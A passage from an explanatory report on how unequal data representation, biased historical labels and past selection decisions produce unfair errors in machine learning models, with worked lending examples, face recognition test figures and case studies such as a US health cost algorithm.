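| How many stars did a book review give? | History | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| | Fantasy | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Did an online student earn a certificate? | Secondary education or less | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| | More than secondary education | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Women | 0.02 | 0.59 |
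| | Men | 0.21 | 0.50 |

In the photo task, pictures of cars and planes had no measurable effect on predictions about horses and birds. In the review data, by contrast, doubling the number of history reviews would reduce the term that depends on their number by about 5%, while doubling the whole dataset would reduce the term that depends on its total size by about 23%. The student and income data follow the same pattern as the reviews. The skin data are mixed, since data on older patients seem to help with younger ones but not the other way around. The depression study described earlier, in which predictions for a small group kept improving as researchers added data from other groups, resembles the review data more than the photos.

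The exponents are rough estimates. A term with an exponent of 0.02 shrinks by about 1% when the data double, so over any realistic range it looks like a constant. For fantasy reviews, the fit put the permanent loss δ_g at zero with a standard deviation of 0.72, which is larger than the fitted value of 0.41 for history reviews. We can't tell from these data whether a loss falls very slowly or never falls. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the estimates too literally.

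They also tested whether a small pilot sample could guide later data collection. Using 2,500 reviews from each genre, they fitted the formula and chose the mix that should minimise the loss of the worse-served genre. On average, this mix worked better than copying the population's mix or taking equal numbers, and it didn't raise the overall loss. But the recommendation varied greatly between pilot samples. For a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, one genre's recommended share ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

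Giving more weight to a scarce group's examples during training is cheaper than collecting new ones. In the two image tasks, reweighting helped most when a group was nearly absent, but it helped less than improving the mix of data. It had little effect on the student and income predictions and made the review predictions worse. Reweighting adds no information about the group, and putting very large weights on a few examples can increase variance because their chance peculiarities have more influence on the model.

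### Why equal samples can leave unequal errors

The scaling law gives every example in the total the same weight, whichever group it comes from. In the shared linear models that Fallah and colleagues analyse, an example from one group can be worth much more than one from another, and the groups can benefit unequally.

Suppose the bank wants to predict how many days late each borrower will pay. It uses one feature, debt, measured as the difference from the average, and must use the same slope for both groups. Debt has a variance of 1 in group A and 4 in group B. In both groups, the number of days late has a variance of 1 around the true line. The bank knows these variances, cares equally about errors in the two groups and has 100 loans from each.

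Following Fallah and colleagues' method, the bank estimates a slope for each group and then combines them. The weights are proportional to the variance of debt, so A's slope gets 1/5 and B's gets 4/5. The variance of the combined slope is about

(1/5)² × 1/100 + (4/5)² × 1/400 = 0.002.

Fallah and colleagues give a formula for the squared error that estimation adds. With a single feature, it reduces to the variance of the slope times the variance of debt, which is 0.002 for group A and 0.008 for group B.

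| Loans to A | Loans to B | Added error for A | Added error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0080 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0068 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 |

Group B's added error is four times group A's in every row, because both come from the same error in the slope the groups share. Changing the mix of loans changes the size of both errors but not their ratio. Adding 300 loans to B reduces both errors far more than adding 300 loans to A, even for members of A. With only 200 loans to divide, the bank would do best to take about 67 from A and 133 from B.

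Fallah and colleagues' simulations, which use 15 features, show the same pattern. With 30 observations from each group, estimation raised the error more in the group whose features had a standard deviation 2.5 times that of the other group's. When the features varied equally, the increases were about the same even though one group supplied 50 observations and the other 30. The best division of a budget also changes if the bank has to estimate how the features vary, and it then comes closer to equal numbers from each group the more the groups' true slopes differ.

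These figures cover only the error due to limited data. If the true slope were 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B, the best shared slope would be 0.34. Using it would add 0.0256 to A's squared error and 0.0064 to B's, however many loans the bank collected. A would then have most of the error from sharing a model, even though B would have most of the error from limited data.

### Predicting where balance matters

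Fitting a scaling law requires training many models. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for neural networks that takes less computation. A network converts an image or text into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and its last layer turns those numbers into a prediction. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis have similar representations, a last layer trained on men should also work for women, but if the representations differ, the last layer needs examples of both.

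Alloula and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap, over all possible regions, between the probabilities that the two groups' representations fall in a region. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They calculate it separately for each label and average the results, so that a disease being more common in one group doesn't count as separation.

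They prove that if the distance is at most ε for every label, and two models share a representation but have last layers trained on different mixes, then

|acc′_a − acc″_a| ≤ 2ε + |acc′ − acc″|,

where acc_a is accuracy for group *a* and acc is overall accuracy. The guarantee is loose. A distance of 0.05 would still allow a group's accuracy to change by 10 percentage points, which is more than most of the changes they observed. It also works in one direction only, since groups can be far apart without the mix having any effect. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments.

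For each characteristic they studied, such as sex or camera angle, Alloula and colleagues built 11 training sets of the same size, with one group's share rising from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They used these sets to further train (fine-tune) existing models. They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, and used the slope to measure sensitivity to balance.

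When models detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, going from none to all of a group's own data raised accuracy by about 0.4 points for groups defined by sex and 0.9 for age, but lowered it by about 0.3 for race. The gain was 3.4 points for groups defined by the angle of the X-ray. Gains were larger in skin images, at 5.8 points for sex, 4.9 for age and 12.9 for the collection that the image came from. When models rated online comments as toxic or not, the gain was 9.4 points for groups defined by whether a comment mentioned sexual orientation.

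The latent distance predicted these differences moderately to very well, with correlations with sensitivity of 0.33 to 0.93 across datasets and methods when the researchers retrained the whole network. These correlations are imprecise because each dataset had only 5 to 11 characteristics. Three common explanations predicted sensitivity less consistently. They are that a group benefits most if it was rare in the original training data, if the model predicted poorly for it, or if one label was much more common than the other. The model's earlier accuracy for a group was significantly correlated with sensitivity in two of the three datasets, label imbalance in one, and rarity in none.

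Alloula and colleagues then applied the method to two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. The groups' representations differed most by imaging procedure and camera angle, and less by age, ethnicity and sex. As predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by procedure or angle raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The correlation between distance and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

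A group's error can be high even when it is not very sensitive to the balance of the data. The experiments kept the total number of examples fixed and replaced one group's examples with another's, so low sensitivity shows only that both groups' examples were about equally useful. More data from either group might still help, or the recorded features might predict poorly for that group. The distance is also hardest to measure for the groups that matter most here, because estimates from small samples tend to be too high. One group in the skin data had only 60 images. Broad categories such as "white" and "non-white" may also hide differences within them. Alloula and colleagues warn that organisations could misuse the findings as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

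### Chest X-ray models trained on different sex ratios

Researchers can test directly whether under-representation causes errors by varying a group's share of the training data while keeping everything else as constant as possible. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients to train networks to detect 14 conditions. Women supplied 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images in each training set. Every set had the same number of images, and the male and female images included the same number of cases of each disease, so a worse result for one sex could not be explained by a smaller dataset or a rarer disease.

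The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than one without it. Over 20 repetitions, models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the training images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. They found the same tendency with three network designs and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays.

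Moving from a balanced set to one with only images from the patient's own sex brought no significant further gain. So once half the images came from women, another image of a woman helped diagnose women about as much as another image of a man. This fits a scaling law in which a group's own examples help a lot at first and much less later.

Because this study varied representation, its results are good evidence that representation caused the gap in these models, but the effect may not hold for X-ray models in general. Alloula and colleagues found almost no effect of sex balance in their X-ray experiment, and they cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which performance on women's medical images stayed the same, or sometimes fell, as the share of women rose. Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. Larrazabal and colleagues studied 14 conditions and started from a network trained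 on everyday photographs, while Alloula and colleagues studied one condition and fine-tuned a model already trained on about 33,000 X-rays of both sexes. A hospital adapting an existing radiology model may therefore gain less from balancing its own data than a developer building a new one.

### Face recognition

Evidence on face recognition is better known but less informative about causes. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. Larrazabal and colleagues cite it for the finding that these systems misclassified darker-skinned women most often. The results apply to products of that time. The study compared how finished systems performed on different groups and didn't vary their training data, so the role of under-representation was inferred rather than tested.

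Rolf and colleagues report that companies responded by collecting more data on the groups with high error rates, which reduced those errors and often raised overall accuracy too. This makes the inference more plausible, but the companies may also have changed their models. Without a comparison in which only the data changed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better representation.

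The US standards agency, NIST, tests systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by a company that sells such software, reports NIST's finding that false positives can differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred. These tests, too, compare finished systems, so they show that a gap exists but not what causes it.

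More detailed official figures come from Britain, where police compare images of unknown suspects with custody photographs. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, evaluates the Cognitec software used for these searches in the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 images. When those images included another picture of the volunteer, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

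The laboratory also ran searches with the volunteer's own picture removed, so any match was false. The software gives each match a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns no matches.

| Threshold | Correct matches found, all volunteers | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
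| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The size of the gap in false positive rates depends heavily on the threshold and on whether the gap is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At 0.80, the rate for Black volunteers was over a hundred times the rate for White volunteers, but this ratio is very uncertain because the White rate's standard error was as large as the rate itself. At 0.70, the ratio was only about four, but the difference had grown to 39 percentage points. The rate also varied widely by sex among Black volunteers, at 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men at the 0.80 threshold. At 0.90, there were no false positives, but correct matches still differed by ethnicity, with the software finding 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers.

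The database in this test held about 30,000 images of each sex in each of the three ethnic groups, so unequal numbers in the database can't explain the gaps. But the laboratory did not examine Cognitec's training images, so under-representation in those images remains a plausible guess. Lighting, image contrast or the design of the software could also contribute.

The mix of photographs police submit also affects who comes under suspicion. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and White men 4%. If the searches matched the demographics of people arrested, the shares would be 9% and 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searches can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

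The government has chosen software from another company, IDEMIA, for a new national service. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that this software can search with high accuracy at settings where performance doesn't vary significantly between groups. Large gaps are evidently avoidable in face recognition. But the two companies' products differ in many ways besides their training data, so the comparison doesn't show that better representation closed the gap.

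Police also have a reason to accept more false positives. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of live face recognition, which scans people in real time, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

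In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the facial recognition algorithm police use for searches after an event was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the inspection, adds that some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several people. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, to be followed up before they acted on it. Better training data might reduce false matches, but it would not stop an officer from treating one as proof.

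## How biased historical labels produce confident errors

Adding examples from a group helps only if their labels are sound. Past discrimination can affect a label in three ways, only two of which make the model's estimates wrong.

### Wrong labels, proxy labels and unjust outcomes

A label can be wrong, for example when the bank's officers are quicker to record late payers as defaulters if they belong to group B. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a paper on building assumptions about bias into a model, describes such errors by the probability of each recorded outcome, given the true outcome and the person's group. For the bank, the key figure would be the probability that its officers record a group B borrower as a defaulter when that borrower actually repaid.

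A label can also accurately record the wrong thing. Suppose many of the bank's loans are still running, so it trains its model to predict late fees instead of defaults. An auditor who compared these labels with the bank's accounts would find no mistakes. But if members of group B receive their wages irregularly, more of them will pay a few days late and still repay in full, so the model will underestimate group B's chance of repaying.

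In the third case the label is correct, but past injustice, such as exclusion from well-paid jobs, helped to cause the outcome. If 40% of group B now default compared with 20% of group A, a model that learns these rates has no estimation error. It may still be unjust to refuse loans to a larger share of group B, because the discrimination they have already suffered would then also deny them credit. Better data would not settle whether the refusals are just, because that depends on who should bear the consequences of past injustice.

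*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* simulates lending with one version in which men and women actually repay at different rates and another in which bias affects only the recorded outcome. As the recording bias grew, the model stayed calibrated against the records but became less calibrated against actual repayment for one of the groups, which a bank with only the records would not have detected.

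### Why more records make the error more certain

Suppose that 70% of borrowers in group B truly repay, and that the bank's officers record 30% of those who repay as defaulters. The share recorded as repaying is then

0.70 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.49,

which is just below the bank's threshold of 0.5. As before, the bank considers only an applicant's group.

| Records from group B | Standard error | Where about 95% of estimates fall | Samples in which the bank refuses group B |
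|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.39 to 0.59 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.46 to 0.52 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.48 to 0.50 | 98% |

With correct labels, a sample of 100 records would lead the bank to refuse group B less than one time in 10,000. With the faulty labels, the estimate is about 0.21 too low however many records the bank has. A small sample gives group B a 46% chance of a random error in its favour, and a large sample removes that chance. With 10,000 records, the bank gets a narrow range around 0.49, so the wrong estimate looks statistically reliable.

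More data can also improve the decision. If the officers mislabelled only 25% of repaid loans, the recorded repayment rate would be 52.5%. The bank would refuse group B in about 27% of samples of 100 records and almost never with 10,000, although its estimate would still be 17.5 percentage points too low. As the bank adds records with the same bias, it becomes more likely to make whichever decision the biased rate implies.

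When the model also uses other features, the biased labels harm particular members of group B. If the officers mislabel 30% of the group's repaid loans, regardless of the borrower's file, the model's estimate for each member is 0.7 times that person's true chance of repaying. A member of group B then needs a true chance of at least 0.71 to reach an estimate of 0.5, while an applicant from group A still needs only 0.50. The bank therefore wrongly refuses everyone in group B whose true chance is between 0.50 and 0.71.

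Better labels can correct this error. *ProbLog4Fairness* estimates the rates of mislabelling from a small part of the data that has both biased and unbiased labels. Suppose the bank checks the account statements of 100 borrowers in group B who did repay, and finds that its officers had recorded 30 of them as defaulters. Dividing the recorded repayment rate, 0.49, by the share of repayers recorded correctly, 0.70, gives an estimated true repayment rate of 0.70. Because the sample is small, the mislabelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%, which puts the true repayment rate between 0.62 and 0.80. That range is wide but well above the threshold, so 100 checked loans would help the bank more than thousands of unchecked ones.

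Without an audit, the bank can't tell whether 70% of group B repaid and its officers mislabelled some of those who did, or only 49% repaid and the labels were all correct. Both would produce a recorded repayment rate of 49%.

### Whether label bias counts as model uncertainty

Account statements would reduce the bank's error, but more loans with the same faulty labels would not. Whether the error counts as model uncertainty therefore depends on the kind of information considered.

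Bhatt and colleagues treat errors in features and labels as aleatoric uncertainty, and representation bias as epistemic uncertainty, because a more diverse sample can reduce that bias. Treating label errors as aleatoric makes some practical sense, since more data of the same sort would not remove them. Bhatt and colleagues add that a different source of data, such as a more reliable clinical test, may still help.

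But one-sided mislabelling shifts the average outcome, whereas ordinary noise makes individual outcomes hard to predict and leaves the average unchanged. One-sided mislabelling can also make outcomes look more predictable. The usual measure of noise for a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). In the lending example, mislabelling raises this measure from 0.21 to 0.25. If only half of group B truly repaid, however, the same mislabelling would give a recorded repayment rate of 35% and lower the measure from 0.25 to 0.23. An analyst who looked for label bias by looking for noisy groups could therefore miss it.

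The mapping also depends on how researchers describe the problem. Bhatt and colleagues discuss over-policing of some communities as representation bias, because it affects which events enter the data. Mitchell and colleagues treat inflated arrests as a faulty measure of crime, which would make the same problem aleatoric.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, include much more in epistemic uncertainty. For them it covers every source of distance between the model's prediction and the true probability, which they sort into three parts:

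- systematic error, which comes from the choice of model family and from the way training restrains the model;
- variation, which comes from the particular sample and from random choices during training;
- a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases on which people use the model.

Biased labels fit best in the last part, because the bank trains on a group with a 49% repayment rate and lends to one with a 70% rate. This view fits the definition of model uncertainty better than Bhatt and colleagues' mapping does, because an audit of the labels could remove the error. But it doesn't make the error easier to detect. Jiménez and colleagues argue that common methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty capture only part of the variation and none of the systematic error, because those methods have no access to the true probabilities.

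Their demonstration uses artificial data with a stretch where the true curve is hard to learn and there is almost no noise. They trained an ensemble, a set of neural networks with different random starting points, and used the disagreement among the networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In that stretch the networks all made much the same mistake, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and the error showed up in the estimate of noise instead. The labels were sound, and the mistake came from the way training smooths a network's predictions. Biased labels would add another error that all the networks share.

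A bank that retrained its model 50 times would have the same problem. If it changed only the random starting point, the disagreement between models would reflect only randomness in training, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out. If it also drew a new sample of its records each time, the disagreement would include the effect of sampling. But about 30% of the repaid loans in every sample would still have the wrong label. With 10,000 records, nearly all the estimates would be within one percentage point of 0.49. This agreement would show that the records determine the estimate, but it couldn't show whether the records are right.

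### A health algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known real case involves a proxy label. US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to choose them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers rarely get.

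The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was a patient's total medical cost in the following year.

The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores, $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the result did not depend only on counting diagnoses.

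Both findings hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the spending gap may reflect barriers that poor patients face even when insured, as well as racial differences in trust and in how doctors treat patients. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

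This label belongs to two of the three cases. It correctly recorded spending, an outcome that injustice had probably helped to cause, and the model predicted spending with little error. But the label was a biased proxy for need. Whether the algorithm made an estimation error depends on what it was supposed to estimate. Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, so the relevant description of the label is that it was a biased proxy.

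A simulation measured the effect by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

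| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. A developer comparing overall performance might still have considered the labels interchangeable, because each model was reasonably good at finding patients who scored high on the other measures.

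Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias, so a shortage of data can't explain these results. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, but kept the same sample, features and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The remaining bias could be larger, because chronic conditions enter the records only if a doctor diagnoses them.

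### Recovering the best rule from mislabelled data

The health researchers could change the label because they had a better one. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that a decision-maker who has only the biased labels can, under certain conditions, use a fairness constraint to recover exactly the rule that would have been most accurate on correct data.

In their model, group B makes up a share *r* of the population. Each group has its own best rule, and both rules approve the same share of people. The true outcome differs from the best rule's prediction with probability η, which is the same for everyone. These assumptions imply that the two groups have equal true repayment rates. Group A's data are correct, but three things can happen to group B's:

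- each person who repaid stays in the data with probability β_pos;
- each person who defaulted stays in with probability β_neg;
- those who repaid and stayed in are mislabelled as defaulters with probability ν.

The constraint is equal opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group. Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that requires equal false negative rates. The bank has to check this constraint on the biased records because it has no others.

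Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the best rule approves 500 of them. Of the people it approves, 70% would repay, as would 30% of those it refuses, so η is 0.3. For simplicity, suppose the bank has a recorded outcome for everyone, including people it would refuse, but officers mislabel 30% of the repaid loans in group B.

| | Best rule approves, recorded as repaid | Best rule approves, recorded as defaulted | Best rule refuses, recorded as repaid | Best rule refuses, recorded as defaulted |
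|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 |
| Group B | 245 | 255 | 105 | 395 |

Without a constraint, the bank would refuse everyone in group B. Among the 500 people it ought to approve, it sees ten more defaults than repayments, so refusing them all appears to result in ten fewer errors than approving them all.

Equal opportunity prevents this for two reasons. First, the best rule still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records. It approves 350 of the 500 good borrowers in group A and 245 of the 350 people in group B whom the officers recorded as repaying, which is 70% in each case. The rates match because good borrowers were mislabelled at random, so those with the right label are still typical. Second, a bank that refused everyone in group B would approve none of that group's good borrowers, so equal opportunity would require it to approve none in group A either.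 That would add 200 errors in group A to avoid ten in group B.

Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, the constrained bank finds the best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β_pos(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_neg] > 0

and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β_neg − ηβ_pos(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

Under the first condition, the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than refusing everyone in both groups. Under the second, it makes fewer than approving everyone. Both conditions are easy to meet when group B is small, because most of the data then come from group A, whose data are correct. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, the bank recovers the best rule at any mislabelling rate below 100%. Sharing a model with a large group put a small group at a disadvantage in the earlier case, but here the small group benefits from the large group's reliable records.

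An equalized odds constraint would rule out the best rule in this example, which approves 30% of recorded defaulters in group A but 39% in group B. The rates differ because some of the recorded defaulters in B are good borrowers. Giving extra weight to group B's recorded repayments until their share matches group A's recovers the best rule if mislabelling is the only fault. This reweighting can fail if the data are also missing some defaulters, because the two faults can cancel out and leave the overall repayment rate looking normal.

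Blum and Stangl rejected statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates, because it fails in some examples. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which it succeeds in the same model, and the example above meets them.

Sharma and Deshpande also show that the two conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient. They then relax the assumptions to let the chance that an outcome differs from the best rule's prediction vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half and the groups still have equal repayment rates. For any distribution of outcomes, they prove a weaker result about rules that may decline to decide, at a fixed penalty, when a person's true probability is too close to one half. If the best such rule satisfies equal opportunity among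 the people it does decide on, a bank that applies the constraint to biased data will make the same decisions about those people, though not necessarily about the borderline cases.

### When the conditions fail

If group B is large and its labels are very bad, the constraint can make things worse for everyone. Suppose the officers in the example mislabelled 60% of group B's repaid loans instead of 30%. Of the 500 people in B whom the bank should approve, only 140 would be recorded as repaying and 360 as defaulting. Refusing them would appear to avoid 220 errors, more than the 200 it would add in group A. The constrained bank would therefore refuse all 2,000 people, whereas without the constraint it would at least have treated group A correctly.

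The assumptions behind the theorem can also fail, which is probably the greater risk. If officers mislabel some kinds of good borrower more than others, those who keep the right label are no longer typical of good borrowers. Suppose the officers mislabelled 30% of the good borrowers in group B whom the best rule approves, and none of those it refuses. The best rule would then approve 245 of the 395 people in group B recorded as repaying, or 62%, compared with 70% in group A. The best rule would therefore fail the test, and the constraint would lead the bank to choose a different one.

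The theorem also assumes equal true repayment rates, so it doesn't apply where past injustice has made the rates differ. The constraint might still be justified there on fairness grounds, but the theorem would no longer guarantee greater accuracy. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption for some settings, such as alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. In such cases, the evidence of equal rates comes from outside the biased records.

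Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited data, while the bank has 100 loans to group B. Even with correct labels, the bank would have only about 70 people from whom to estimate the share of good borrowers it approves, giving a standard error of around five percentage points. Sharma and Deshpande find that the constraint eventually stops working if the same distortion recurs and some defaulters' records disappear each time the data are collected. They acknowledge that simple models like these can't fully represent biases that result from complex interactions over time.

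### Tests that add errors to real data

Researchers rarely know the correct labels in real data, so they usually start with labels they treat as correct and add errors to them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, did this in eight settings drawn from seven datasets. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They tested every model on the original labels.

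The table shows the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model identifies. The last column shows how well the other features predict a person's group, measured by the AUC of a model trained to do so. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Setting | No added bias | Group removed from training | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Features reveal group |
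|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
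| Skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

In most settings, flipping a fifth of the positive labels widened the gap more than removing all of the group's data. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that research overemphasises under-representation. The results support this for these datasets, where a model trained on one group often works about as well for the other. They are weaker support for a general rule, because the gap grew without women's data in the X-ray and income tasks, and the previous section described tasks in which a group's own examples matter a great deal.

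The results also suggest that when labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. With 20% of positive labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight settings. But in five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation, so the evidence is weak. The results better support the more modest conclusion that adding badly labelled examples from a group may not help that group.

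The last column of the table helps explain why the damage varies. When the features reveal who belongs to the group, a model can learn to score its members lower and leave everyone else's predictions unchanged. When they don't, the flipped labels affect predictions for both groups. In the employment data, the true positive rate fell for the advantaged group too, which kept the gap small. A model can therefore become worse for both groups even when the gap between them is small.

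The test labels in this study are the original records, which may themselves be biased. For example, policing may have biased the COMPAS data. How far to trust a fairness measurement based on doubtful labels is a separate problem.

Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct. They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by random amounts averaging *b* points, and trained models on the altered scores.

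Their first models used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. The researchers left out gender as a feature, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly. Even after they replaced names, pronouns and other obvious clues, a model ranked a random man and woman correctly by gender about 81% of the time. The models therefore passed on most of the bias. To measure this, the researchers compared male and female versions of the same application, and derived the formula

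bias = (bias with correct labels) + 2*b* × (how far the changed application shifts the predicted chance that the applicant is male).

The last factor was 0.91, so the models reproduced about 91% of the two-sided gap in the labels. If a programme admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, women's share of those admitted fell to almost zero when *b* reached 2.5. The average true score of those admitted also fell, because less qualified men replaced better qualified women.

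The model's predictions were biased even when the labels were correct. On average, it scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower. Islev and colleagues attribute this to relevant information that the embeddings missed and that was correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a stand-in for it. They suggest that the same thing might explain why a hiring tool at Amazon marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which people usually blame on biased hiring records.

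The researchers then replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of recommendations. A language model scored each application on these measures. Models trained on the scores showed almost no bias between male and female versions, and they selected the best-qualified classes and the most women at every level of added bias.

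The embedding models were more accurate than the models based on the 396 measures when judged against the altered scores, but less accurate when judged against the original scores. A developer with only the biased labels would have chosen the wrong model after the usual test on held-out data. This agrees with an earlier result by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, which Islev and colleagues build on. That work showed that extra features can make predictions of the true outcome worse when labels are biased, because the features help the model predict the bias.

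The experiment favoured the new method in two ways. The added bias depended only on gender, which the 396 measures leave out, and the officers whose scores were treated as the truth had also helped choose the measures. Real evaluators may instead undervalue something women do more often, such as public service. A model could learn that bias through a legitimate feature, and Islev and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule this out.

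## How past decisions limit what is known about a group

Blum and Stangl's example assumed that the bank had an outcome for every applicant. A real bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision are called selective labels. They also arise in bail decisions and in hiring, where an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. The general difficulty, according to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a new decision system come from the system that people want to improve.

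A bank trains a model on past borrowers and refuses applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is low. It then observes whether the people it approved repay, adds those loans to its records and retrains the model. Because the new records cover the kinds of people the bank already approves, its estimates become more precise for them but may stay as uncertain as before for the people it refuses.

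### When an early error lasts

Suppose again that the bank considers only an applicant's group, and that 100 members of group B apply each year. The table shows three cases, assuming that new loans are repaid at exactly the true rate.

| | True rate 55%, unlucky start | True rate 45%, lucky start | True rate 55%, unlucky start, ten trial loans a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 loans | 0.470, refuse | 0.520, approve | 0.470, refuse all but ten |
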